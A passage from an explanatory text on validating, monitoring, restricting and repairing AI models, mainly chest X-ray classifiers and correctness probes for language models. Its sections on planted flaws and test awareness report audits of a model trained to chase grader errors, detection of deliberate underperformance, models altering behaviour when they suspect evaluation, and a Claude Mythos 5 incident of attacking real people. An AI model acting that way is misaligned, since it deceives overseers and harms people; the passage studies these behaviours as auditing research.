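Zech and colleagues point out that chest drains may be present wherever hospitals treat pneumothorax, so testing a model at more hospitals would not necessarily reveal that it relies on drains to detect the condition. Sorting or rebalancing the test cases can reveal this kind of shortcut. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (Janizek, Erion and DeGrave, 2020) describes a hip-fracture classifier that used patients' age and sex, the scanner model and the hospital department. It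 did no better than chance once researchers had balanced the test set for these variables.

Janizek and colleagues worked on a shortcut of the second kind. In their training data, pneumonia was nearly twice as common in X-rays taken from back to front as in those taken from front to back (3.9% against 2.1%). At most hospitals it is more common in front-to-back X-rays, because staff X-ray the sickest patients from the front with portable machines. The researchers trained a second network to guess the view from the classifier's pneumonia score, and trained the classifier to make those guesses fail. This classifier did better than a standard one on X-rays from another hospital, although it was trained on no data from there. The researchers chose to target the view because they knew how hospitals take X-rays. Relevance maps might also have suggested it, but in a test at the first hospital, using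 the view would have raised the classifier's score.

Inspecting a model will not detect a drift in case mix, because the drift happens outside the model. But someone who knows that the model's outputs depend on the hospital department can predict that opening a new ward will affect them, and can test for the effect before the ward opens.

To measure calibration, researchers often sort predictions into groups with similar stated risks. The expected calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed risk, weighted by the size of each group:

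ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |observed_b − stated_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. Suppose 800 patients have a stated risk of 5% and 6% of them fall ill, while another 200 have a stated risk of 40% and 25% fall ill. The error is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.8 percentage points, even though the model overstates the risk by 15 points for the patients it rates as high-risk. Inspection alone would not reveal this, even in a fully readable model, because the model's curves show how it reaches 40%, not how many patients with that score fall ill.

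Faulty labels are the hardest of the five to detect. At Mount Sinai, the software that labelled the films from radiologists' reports counted pneumonia as present whenever a radiologist explicitly mentioned it as a possibility. A network could match such labels perfectly and still detect the disease poorly, and a test on films labelled the same way would not reveal the problem. The asthma rule, which doctors found by reading a model, was a related case, because deaths under normal care were the wrong outcome for deciding whom to send home. New data would expose faulty labels only if someone collected a better measure of the outcome, for instance by having several radiologists re-examine the films.

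Many published studies neither inspect a model's workings properly nor test it properly on new data. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies that offered explanations of their models. Only two had validated the model on data from another institution or region, and none had tested whether the explanations matched what the model used. Fifty-six of the studies checked whether the highlighted areas looked anatomically plausible, but mostly by eye. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* (Haj Qasem, Al Sariera and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that most studies used a single dataset or institution, and that performance often fell substantially at other institutions.

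### Recurring local validation

A model that passed at five other hospitals may still fail at a sixth, or at the first five a year later. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) therefore argue, in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, that each hospital should test a model on its own patients before using it and keep testing it afterwards. In outline, the process works as follows:

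1. Run the model on recent local patients without showing staff its outputs, and compare the outputs with what happened to the patients.
2. Record its accuracy and calibration, overall and for important groups of patients, as a baseline.
3. Repeat the measurements on a schedule, and whenever the model, the equipment or the patients change.
4. Investigate if the results move away from the baseline by more than an agreed margin.

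Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, proposes a similar scheme with checks at least once a year. The supplier produces the evidence and the health system verifies it. Kelly also wants evidence that the model's confidence falls for unfamiliar patients. Many of these measures have no accepted threshold for failure, so each hospital would have to set its own. Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, describe regulators' expectations for monitoring after release as incompletely defined, particularly for models that continue to learn.

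Small hospitals may have too few pneumonia cases to test a model precisely. If a model detects 80% of pneumonias, a test with 39 positive films, as in Indiana, would measure that figure to within about 13 percentage points. Where 1% of films show pneumonia, a hospital needs about 3,900 films to collect 39 positive ones, so a serious decline in the model's performance could go unnoticed for months.

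Using the model can also distort later tests. If an alert prompts doctors to give antibiotics in time, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert will look like a false alarm. The model's measured accuracy could therefore fall because its alerts helped patients. Comparing wards that use the alerts with wards that don't would be a better test, although it would take longer.

Local validation also cannot reveal a shortcut that keeps working on local data. If nearly all pneumothorax X-rays at a hospital show a chest drain, a network that relies on drains to detect pneumothorax will pass validation there every year.

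### Language models with a planted flaw

No test set can represent everything people ask a language model to do, so a harmful behaviour may appear only on prompts that no tester tries. To compare ways of finding such behaviour, researchers plant a known flaw in a model and ask auditors to identify it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the systems grading its answers would score highly, even when those scores were mistaken. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. This suggests that deeper access helps, but it does not show how much inspecting the model's internals contributed, because the successful teams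 also got important clues from searching the training data.

AuditBench, the benchmark of 56 models with planted behaviours, allows a closer comparison, and behavioural methods did better on it. Tools for reading the models' internals sometimes helped the investigating agent, but it did best with a tool that used other language models to generate a wide variety of prompts.

Planted flaws can also include deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. In December 2025, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, published an exercise that compared ten methods of detecting it. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Methods that relied only on the models' outputs failed when a model imitated a weaker one convincingly. Probes of internal activations were more promising, but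 simple probes could give misleading results because of how the first team had trained the models. Briefly training a model on a correct demonstration restored its full performance, but it also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

The three exercises do not show that either approach is better in general. Varied prompting works well when some prompt will trigger the behaviour and an auditor can recognise it. Internal evidence is more useful when the model's outputs look normal, as they do in sandbagging. The auditors in all three exercises also knew that there was probably something to find, which auditors of an ordinary model would not know.

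### When a model suspects a test

A language model may behave differently if it detects signs of a test, whereas a chest X-ray network processes a film the same way whether or not anyone is checking the result. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes tests on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

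Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test cases. If every case represents ordinary use, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3% (at 95% confidence). If only the 4% of cases in which the model shows no suspicion represent ordinary use, there are 40 useful results, and the failure rate could be as high as 7%. The 7% figure is pessimistic, because a model can suspect a test and still behave as it normally would.

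It is therefore important to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, and internal evidence can help to show this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine transcripts from its automated audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, internal signs of test awareness appeared to be connected to a specific choice the model made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Researchers could estimate this with an ablation, suppressing the internal signal for being in a test and, as a control, some unrelated signals.

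Bad behaviour in a test is still strong evidence even if the model suspects it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the evaluation it was taking. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but for invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. An evaluator who dismissed these attacks because the model mentioned a simulation would have overlooked behaviour that the model had already directed at real people outside the test.

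## Setting limits on use, repairing or withdrawing a model

A team that finds a fault in a model can restrict the model to certain cases, repair it or withdraw it. Restricting it is usually quickest because the model doesn't have to change. But before acting on an output, someone must be able to tell whether the model handles that kind of case well.

### Turning a finding into a rule

Knowing that a network relies on chest drains does not tell a doctor what to do with the next film. To turn a finding into a rule, the team needs to:

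1. Name the condition under which the model's evidence is sound. For the pneumonia model, it might be that the patient has no history of asthma or the other conditions that misleadingly lowered its predictions.
2. Find a way to detect the condition in each case before anyone knows the right answer. A patient's record may be enough, but a mark on an image may need a person or a second model to find it.
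3. Measure accuracy separately on cases inside and outside the condition, using data from the place where the model will work.
4. Decide what happens to the cases outside. Staff might review the output, for example, or never see it.

Limiting a model's use to certain cases is a form of selective prediction, in which a model answers some cases and abstains on others. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) describes selective prediction as a pair of functions. The model f produces an output, and a selection function g releases it if g(x) = 1 and withholds it if g(x) = 0. Coverage is the share of cases with g(x) = 1, and risk is the error rate among those cases. Usually g compares the model's confidence with a threshold, but it can instead check for a known condition, which is useful when a shortcut makes the model confident for the wrong reason.

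### What a limit saves

Suppose again that a review costs 5 and an accepted error costs 100, so an output is worth accepting unchecked only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. In an invented set of 100 cases, 80 contain the evidence the task calls for. The model is right on 97% of those 80 and 72% of the other 20, which makes it right on 92% overall.

Accepting all 100 outputs lets through 8 errors, which cost 800. Reviewing all of them costs 500. Reviewing only the 20 costs 100, and the 2.4 errors expected among the other 80 cost 240, for a total of 340. A team that knew only the model's overall accuracy of 92% would have reviewed everything.

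At a new site, only 30 cases in 100 contain the right evidence:

| Policy | First site (80 inside, 20 outside) | New site (30 inside, 70 outside) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 800 | 2,050 |
| Review everything | 500 | 500 |
| Review only the cases outside | 340 | 440 |

The same rule is still the cheapest policy, but it saves much less. Each case inside the limits costs 3 on average if accepted and 5 if reviewed, so accepting it saves 2. The total saving is 160 at the first site and 60 at the second. This assumes that the model is still right on 97% of the cases inside the limits. If its accuracy there fell to 94%, each accepted case would cost 6 on average, and reviewing everything would be cheaper.

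### When the condition is hard to detect

The example also assumes that staff always know which cases are outside. Accepting one of those by mistake costs 28 on average instead of 5. If the detector misses 10% of them, staff at the first site accept two by mistake and the total rises from 340 to 386, which is still less than the cost of reviewing everything. At the new site, they accept seven by mistake and the total rises from 440 to 601, so the hospital would do better to review everything. A detector that is good enough for one site can therefore be too poor for another. Accepting 80 cases at random at the first site and reviewing the rest would cost 740, which is more than reviewing everything.

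Sending a sound case to review by mistake adds only 2 to the loss. If r is the probability that a case is outside the limits, accepting it has an average loss of 3 + 25r, which is less than the loss of 5 from review only when r is below 0.08. Doubtful cases should therefore go to review.

The drain detector also needs to be tested on local data. If it was trained on one hospital's films, it might miss a different type of drain used elsewhere, and the films it missed would look like ordinary accepted cases.

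### What happens outside the limits

*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in companies, points out that the share of cases a system defers to reviewers does not show whether the system is acceptable, because it leaves out what happens to those cases. Overloaded reviewers may do little better than the model.

Withholding an output can also change the reviewer's decision. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment on clinical decisions with 135 predictions about pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. The model averaged 10% accuracy on 28 of the predictions and 91% on the rest. Hiding the 28 reduced the harm from following bad advice, but participants then missed more cases of disease. The researchers chose the 28 knowing the right answers, which a hospital would not have. A limit on use therefore needs to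 be tested on the whole decision process, including the diagnoses people miss when the model's prediction is hidden.

### Ways to repair a model

If too many cases fall outside the limits, repairing the model may be worthwhile. Most repairs need group labels, which record both the class of each training example and whether the example contains the cue. With two classes and one cue, there are four groups.

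| Repair | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the cue from the data | The training examples | A way to edit the cue without altering real evidence |
| Reweighting groups (Group DRO) | The weight of each group in training, with more for groups that have high error | Group labels for all training and validation data |
| Retraining the last layer (DFR) | Only the final layer, using equal numbers from each group | A balanced set, preferably of examples the model has not seen |
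| Suppressing an internal direction (P-ClArC) | The activations, from which it removes the cue's signal | Examples of one class with and without the cue |
| Penalising reliance on the cue (RR-ClArC) | The training objective | The same examples, and a well-chosen penalty |

One way to remove the cue is to mask it in every image. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) also describes adding new examples until the cue no longer predicts the label.

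P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both begin by finding a direction v in the network's activations that represents the cue. One way is to subtract the average activations of images without the cue from those of images with it. P-ClArC then replaces the activations a with

a′ = a − v[v · (a − z)]

where v has length 1 and z is the average for images without the cue. Suppose a = (3, 5), z = (2, 1) and the cue lies entirely along the second number, so v = (0, 1). The result is (3, 1). The first number is untouched, and the second now has the value typical of images without the cue. If evidence of disease also lay partly along v, the repair would remove some of that too.

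RR-ClArC leaves the activations alone and adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ(∇f · v)²

Here ∇f describes how the output responds to small changes in the activations, so the penalty is large when the output is sensitive to the cue. A larger λ suppresses the cue more strongly but may reduce accuracy. An older variant penalises attributions to parts of an image that experts have marked as irrelevant.

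### A comparison with very little data

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared four of these repairs with a fifth, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). CFKD alters images so that the classifier's answer changes, and a teacher, normally a human expert, judges whether the true class has changed too. If the true class hasn't changed, CFKD adds the altered image to the training data with its original label, which teaches the classifier to ignore the alteration.

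Each of the five datasets had a different cue. In artificial pictures of squares, it was the brightness of the background. In photographs of smiling and unsmiling people, it was the opacity of a watermark, and in photographs of people with and without blond hair, it was gender. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images with and without breast cancer metastases, it was the colour cast of each hospital's images. In images of ovarian follicles, it was the follicle's size.

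The first four datasets each had two versions. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, the cue was evenly split in one class and almost constant in the other. Each version had 800 training and 200 validation images, so the smallest groups had just 8 training and 2 validation images each. The researchers used the follicle data unaltered.

The table gives the average accuracy across the four groups, in per cent, when every method except CFKD had correct group labels:

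| Dataset | Unrepaired | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
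| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD came first on six of the nine versions, but the comparison favoured it somewhat. Its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which a team with a real shortcut problem would not have. Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD. DFR had to reuse training images that the network had usually memorised, which left DFR little to learn from. It did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of 8. The researchers also repaired only one network per version, so differences of a few points mean little.

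None of the repairs made a model safe to accept everywhere. The best average accuracy, 94.5%, is just below the 95% threshold in the worked example, and that model was 88.3% accurate in its worst group. A repair can also do harm that the average doesn't show. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD left the average at 75.4% but lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

### Finding the groups and choosing the repair

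Teams rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters relevance maps. They got no usable labels for four of the nine versions. Automatic clustering almost never worked, and they had to draw most of the clusters by hand on plots of the maps. On the symmetric smiling data, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a group with only 10 true members, and just 6 of the 30 belonged there. On one version of Camelyon17, it picked out images with a black bar across them instead of those with the colour cast.

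Poor labels could make a repair harmful. RR-ClArC raised accuracy on the follicles from 72.5% to 79.8% with correct labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels. CFKD needs no group labels, but someone still has to judge the altered images. The researchers could not explain why CFKD failed on asymmetric Camelyon17.

Validation data was still scarce even with correct labels. With two images in a group, measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose a team tries 100 settings of a repair, each with an even chance of classifying any one of four rare validation images correctly. About six settings will get all four right by luck, and the team may choose one of them. For P-ClArC on the asymmetric blond data, the setting that did best in validation did not do best on the large test set. A team with so few validation images would probably gain more from collecting images of the rare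 groups than from trying more repairs.

### Why a repaired model needs the whole inspection again

Removing one shortcut can expose another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this with a simple model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the right answer. Suppose a bird classifier gives the bird a weight of 2 and relies on two shortcuts, the background with a weight of 1.5 and a watermark with a weight of 3. If the background points to the right answer and the watermark to the wrong one, the total is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the classifier is right. After a repair that removes the background's influence, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier is wrong. The repair still helps in the worst case, where both shortcuts mislead, because it raises the total from −2.5 to −1.

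Alavi found the same pattern in a network trained on real photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark. The repair replaced the cue at random in the training images:

| Cue removed | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | – | 93.4% |
| Watermark | – | 86.2% | 85.8% |
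| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

These results depended on exact edits. When a generative model made the edits, worst-group accuracy reached only 78.9%, and the edits often failed to change the background. Edits that changed the bird but kept the old label lowered accuracy more. When they made up 5% of the edits in the background repair, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. Someone therefore needs to check a sample of the edited images before training.

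Prompting a language model to correct a known flaw can fail, and can make the model less accurate. *Beacon* (2025) tested instructions meant to stop models from flattering users. An instruction to ignore emotional framing lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 88.0% to 78.67%. Most of its errors still involved emotional framing, and a new type of error appeared. *SpurLens* (2025) found that no prompting strategy removed the reliance of image-and-text models on misleading cues. Changing the training worked better in *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), where agents had learned to call a tool whenever a certain cue appeared in the prompt. A reward for using tools only when necessary nearly eliminated this behavior without reducing accuracy.

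A repaired model is in effect a new model, so evidence gathered before the repair no longer supports the existing limits on use. The team has to look again for the cues the model relies on, test them by intervention, and measure accuracy and calibration in every group, including groups the repair was not meant to affect. These tests need new data, because the repair will look better than it is on the data used to choose it.

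### When to withdraw a model

Limits and repairs both have a point beyond which they are not worth pursuing. A team should withdraw a model from a task if any of these holds:

- No group of cases that staff can recognise clears the accept-or-review threshold on recent local data.
- Staff cannot detect the condition reliably enough, or there are too few of them to review the cases outside it.
- The model is reliable only on cases where nobody needs it.
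- The limits save less than it costs to run and monitor the model.
- A repair has failed on new data, or there are too few cases to tell whether it worked.

The pneumothorax network meets the first and third criteria for withdrawal from use in finding new cases. Even on films with a drain, its positive calls were right less than 95% of the time, and doctors had already treated those patients. Withdrawal can be limited to one use, and the same network might still be good enough to help researchers count treated cases in an archive. A model withdrawn under these criteria might also help someone who reviews every case anyway, but that would need separate evidence.

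If accuracy falls sharply and nobody knows why, suspending the model while the team investigates is safer than guessing at new limits. The EU's AI Act also requires providers to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system if they have reason to think it breaks the rules, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. This duty takes effect in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and in August 2028 for others.

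### Monitoring the share of cases outside the limits

In the worked example, the model was unchanged at the new site, but 70% of cases there were outside the limits instead of 20%. The same shift can happen gradually at one hospital. Staff can count the cases outside the limits the same day, but they have to wait for diagnoses or outcomes to measure accuracy.

Suppose a hospital processes 500 cases a week and expects 20% of them to fall outside the model's limits of use. The number flagged each week should average 100, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.2 × 0.8), or about 9. A count above 127 or below 73 is more than three standard deviations from the average and deserves investigation. If the true share rose to 30%, the count would average 150, and the hospital would probably notice within a week. A falling count can also mean a problem, because a new scanner might have stopped the detector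 from recognising cases it should flag.

The share can also stay the same while accuracy inside the limits declines, so staff need to check a fairly large random sample of accepted outputs. If the model is right on 97 of 100 sampled cases, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, too wide to rule out a true accuracy below 95%. With 1,000 cases, the margin is about 1 point. Reviewing 1,000 cases at 5 each costs 5,000, as much as 50 accepted errors, so a small hospital may need to pool its results with other hospitals that use the same version of the model.

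The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) recommends tracking how often radiologists disagree with the AI, along with changes in patients, referrals and disease prevalence. It advises each department to put one person in charge of monitoring and to be especially vigilant after updates to the model, scanners or image-processing software.

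That person needs to know in advance what to do when a number changes. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, found that practitioners lacked trusted standards for monitoring and were often unsure of the plan once they detected an anomaly. A hospital can decide on its responses when it sets the limits. It might plan to check the detector and the patient mix if the count exceeds 127 and, if accuracy in the audit falls below 95%, to send every case back to review until the team finds the cause.

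## Predicting from internal activations whether an answer is correct

Leading language models still guess when they do not know an answer, and a guess usually reads like any other answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports results from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed, instead of declining to answer, on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, and GPT-6.2 Sol did so on 55%. About three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

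These rates differ from the share of answers that are wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Out of every 100 questions, it therefore guessed wrong on about 5 and declined about 37, so roughly 7% of its answers were wrong. A model with the same accuracy and a guessing rate of 59% would get about 25 wrong, or 30% of its answers.

A model's internal activations might show which answers are guesses when the text doesn't. Researchers test this with probes, which they have mostly built for open models so far because a probe needs access to the activations. The experiments below used models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and none included the models just named.

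### Building a probe

At each layer, a transformer represents every token as a list of numbers, h. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability that the answer is correct:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Suppose h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives p = 0.82. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same. To build a probe, a team needs to:

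1. Collect questions with known answers, as similar as possible to those that users will ask.
2. Run the model on them, mark each answer right or wrong, and save the activations at several layers and tokens.
3. Fit w and b on most of the questions.
4. Choose the layer and token using questions set aside for that purpose, then measure the AUROC on questions that played no part in fitting or choosing.
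5. Check the calibration of p, and correct it if necessary.
6. Set the threshold above which people may accept an answer unchecked.

The labels record what one model got right, so a new version of the model needs new labels and a new probe.

Kadavath and colleagues tested a probe of this kind on proprietary models in 2022, according to *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025). In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier called SAPLMA to predict from activations whether a statement is true. It improved on methods that use the probabilities a model assigns to its words, according to *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025). Much of the later work concerns when to read the activations.

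### Before the model answers

The earliest useful moment is the last token of the question. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues read six open models there. They did not fit w by trial and error, but averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly (μ_true) and incorrectly (μ_false), and took the difference:

w = μ_true − μ_false

score = (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖

Here μ is the point halfway between the two averages and ‖w‖ is the length of w. A positive score means the question lies on the same side of μ as those the model usually gets right. A team would still have to calibrate the score to turn it into a probability.

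The researchers trained the probe only on trivia questions, then tried it on other subjects. They compared it with a classifier that saw only the text of the question, and with the model's own stated confidence. The AUROCs for the largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, were:

| Questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.826 | 0.759 | 0.580 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.708 | 0.583 | 0.594 |
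| Countries of cities | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.694 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.770 | 0.568 | 0.665 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.835 | 0.449 | 0.913 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.499 | 0.573 | 0.598 |

The probe was the best method on all four kinds of factual question, but it did no better than guessing on word problems. For the other five models, the text-only classifier beat the probe on trivia, which both were trained on, but usually did worse than the probe on other subjects. Evidently, some of what makes a trivia question easy shows in its wording.

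The researchers used 10,000 trivia questions to choose a layer. Early layers predicted correctness poorly. Performance levelled off around the middle of the network, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end. The probe worked fairly well with 160 questions, and with 2,560 it matched the results from all 48,540. Fitting it took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor, but collecting the activations and answers for the whole study took about 160 hours on graphics processors.

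A question-only probe is useful for routing questions, because it can flag doubtful ones for a person before the model writes anything. But its score doesn't depend on the answer the model then gives. If the model would answer a question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, the score doesn't indicate whether the user received a correct answer.

### At the answer and just after it

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) read the activations slightly later, at the first token of the output, and used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, instead of a linear probe. Across six models, it predicted whether the answer was correct with about 75% accuracy. This is less impressive than it sounds because always predicting the more common outcome on their trivia questions would have been 57% to 74% accurate, depending on the model. Using the activations raised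 accuracy over this baseline from 73.5% to 78.5% for Gemma 2 9B and from 56.7% to 78.2% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A model often writes several words before it reaches the answer. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", only "Hartford" determines whether the sentence answers the question correctly. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on tokens like this one, which they call exact answer tokens, and compared them with other positions and methods. Their AUCs for two models on three tasks were:

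| Method | Mistral 7B: trivia | Mistral 7B: pronouns | Mistral 7B: maths | Llama 3 8B: trivia | Llama 3 8B: pronouns | Llama 3 8B: maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Lowest score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
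| Probe at the last token of the output | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The signal was strong at the end of the question, weakened as the model wrote, and peaked at the answer. Probing at the answer improved predictions greatly for mathematics but only slightly for Llama's trivia answers. A probe there can use what the model has said, which probably explains much of the improvement. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) studied 12 models and found consistent trends at three tokens in or near the answer, so the signal does not seem to depend on one exact position.

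Reading activations at the answer tokens requires locating those tokens first. Orgad and colleagues used another language model to find them, which takes some extra computation. The method also suits short factual answers better than a page of medical advice, where correctness may depend on many tokens.

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, showed Gemma 3 27B its own trivia answers and asked whether each was correct. A probe on the activations at the line break just after the answer predicted the model's verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. When the researchers corrupted the information about the answer and then restored the line-break activations, the model regained its ability to detect errors. This is good evidence that the model uses this signal, which a probe alone could not show.

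However, the 0.986 measures how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well it predicts whether the answer is right. Gemma approved 98% of its correct answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It had answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, so only about 82% of the answers it approved were right. Even a probe that predicted the verdicts perfectly would be no better than the verdicts themselves for deciding which answers to rely on.

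### While the model reasons

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and an early warning that the answer will be wrong could save computation and the user's time. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested how early correctness can be predicted on 1,500 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. After only four tokens of reasoning, a linear probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.84. A baseline that combined reasoning length with the model's uncertainty about its next token never exceeded 0.59.

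Some of that 0.84 comes from distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Qwen3-8B, the study's main reasoning model, solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, ranking the problems by difficulty label alone would give an AUC of about 0.77. The probe's AUC after four tokens was 0.77 on the easy problems alone and 0.72 on the hard ones alone. These two figures are more relevant to a user whose questions are all of similar difficulty.

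The probe may also have scored well partly by predicting which solutions would reach the length limit. David allowed at most 512 tokens per solution, and 566 of the 1,500 solutions reached that limit. That cue would be useless in a product with a longer limit.

Another risk is that a probe picks up which answer the model will give instead of whether that answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, gave Qwen3-4B simple yes-or-no problems and made it write several lines before its verdict. At each token, they calculated the probability that the model would eventually answer "yes" or "no". Its preference settled an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict. In one task, the model was right 84% of the time, but its settled preference always matched its verdict, even when the verdict was wrong. An internal signal can therefore appear early and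 be strong and stable without being evidence that the answer is correct.

### Predicting whether the model would change its answer

All these probes learn from answers that somebody has marked right or wrong. Semantic entropy offers a way to train one without such labels. It is based on the idea that a model which knows an answer will repeat it, while a model that is guessing will give different answers on different attempts. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, describe how to calculate it:

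1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together because each implies the other.
3. Calculate the entropy from the share of answers in each group, p_k:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

If all ten answers are Paris, H is 0. If five are Naples, three are Rome and two are Berlin, H is about 1.03. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

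Repeated sampling takes five to ten times as much computation per question. Kossen and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe to predict from the activations of a single answer whether the semantic entropy would be high or low. They need repeated sampling only to collect training data, and the trained probe adds almost no computation to each answer. The probe can also use the activations at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything.

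These probes predicted errors on new tasks better than probes trained directly on correctness, but not as well as the full sampling method. A team might use the probe on every question and the sampling method only on the doubtful ones.

However, a model can be consistently wrong. If it has learned a common misconception, it may repeat it ten times out of ten, and its semantic entropy will be zero. Orgad and colleagues distinguish errors that a model makes consistently from those it makes only occasionally, and found that probes can predict the type. They also found questions on which the model usually gave a wrong answer, which would look dependable under repeated sampling, even though its activations pointed to the correct one.

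The choice between a probe and sampling also depends on access to the model's activations. A hospital that uses a language model through a supplier's service usually cannot see them, so only the supplier could add a probe. The hospital could still calculate semantic entropy itself, because the simplest version needs only the text of the answers.

### Familiar names and unfamiliar facts

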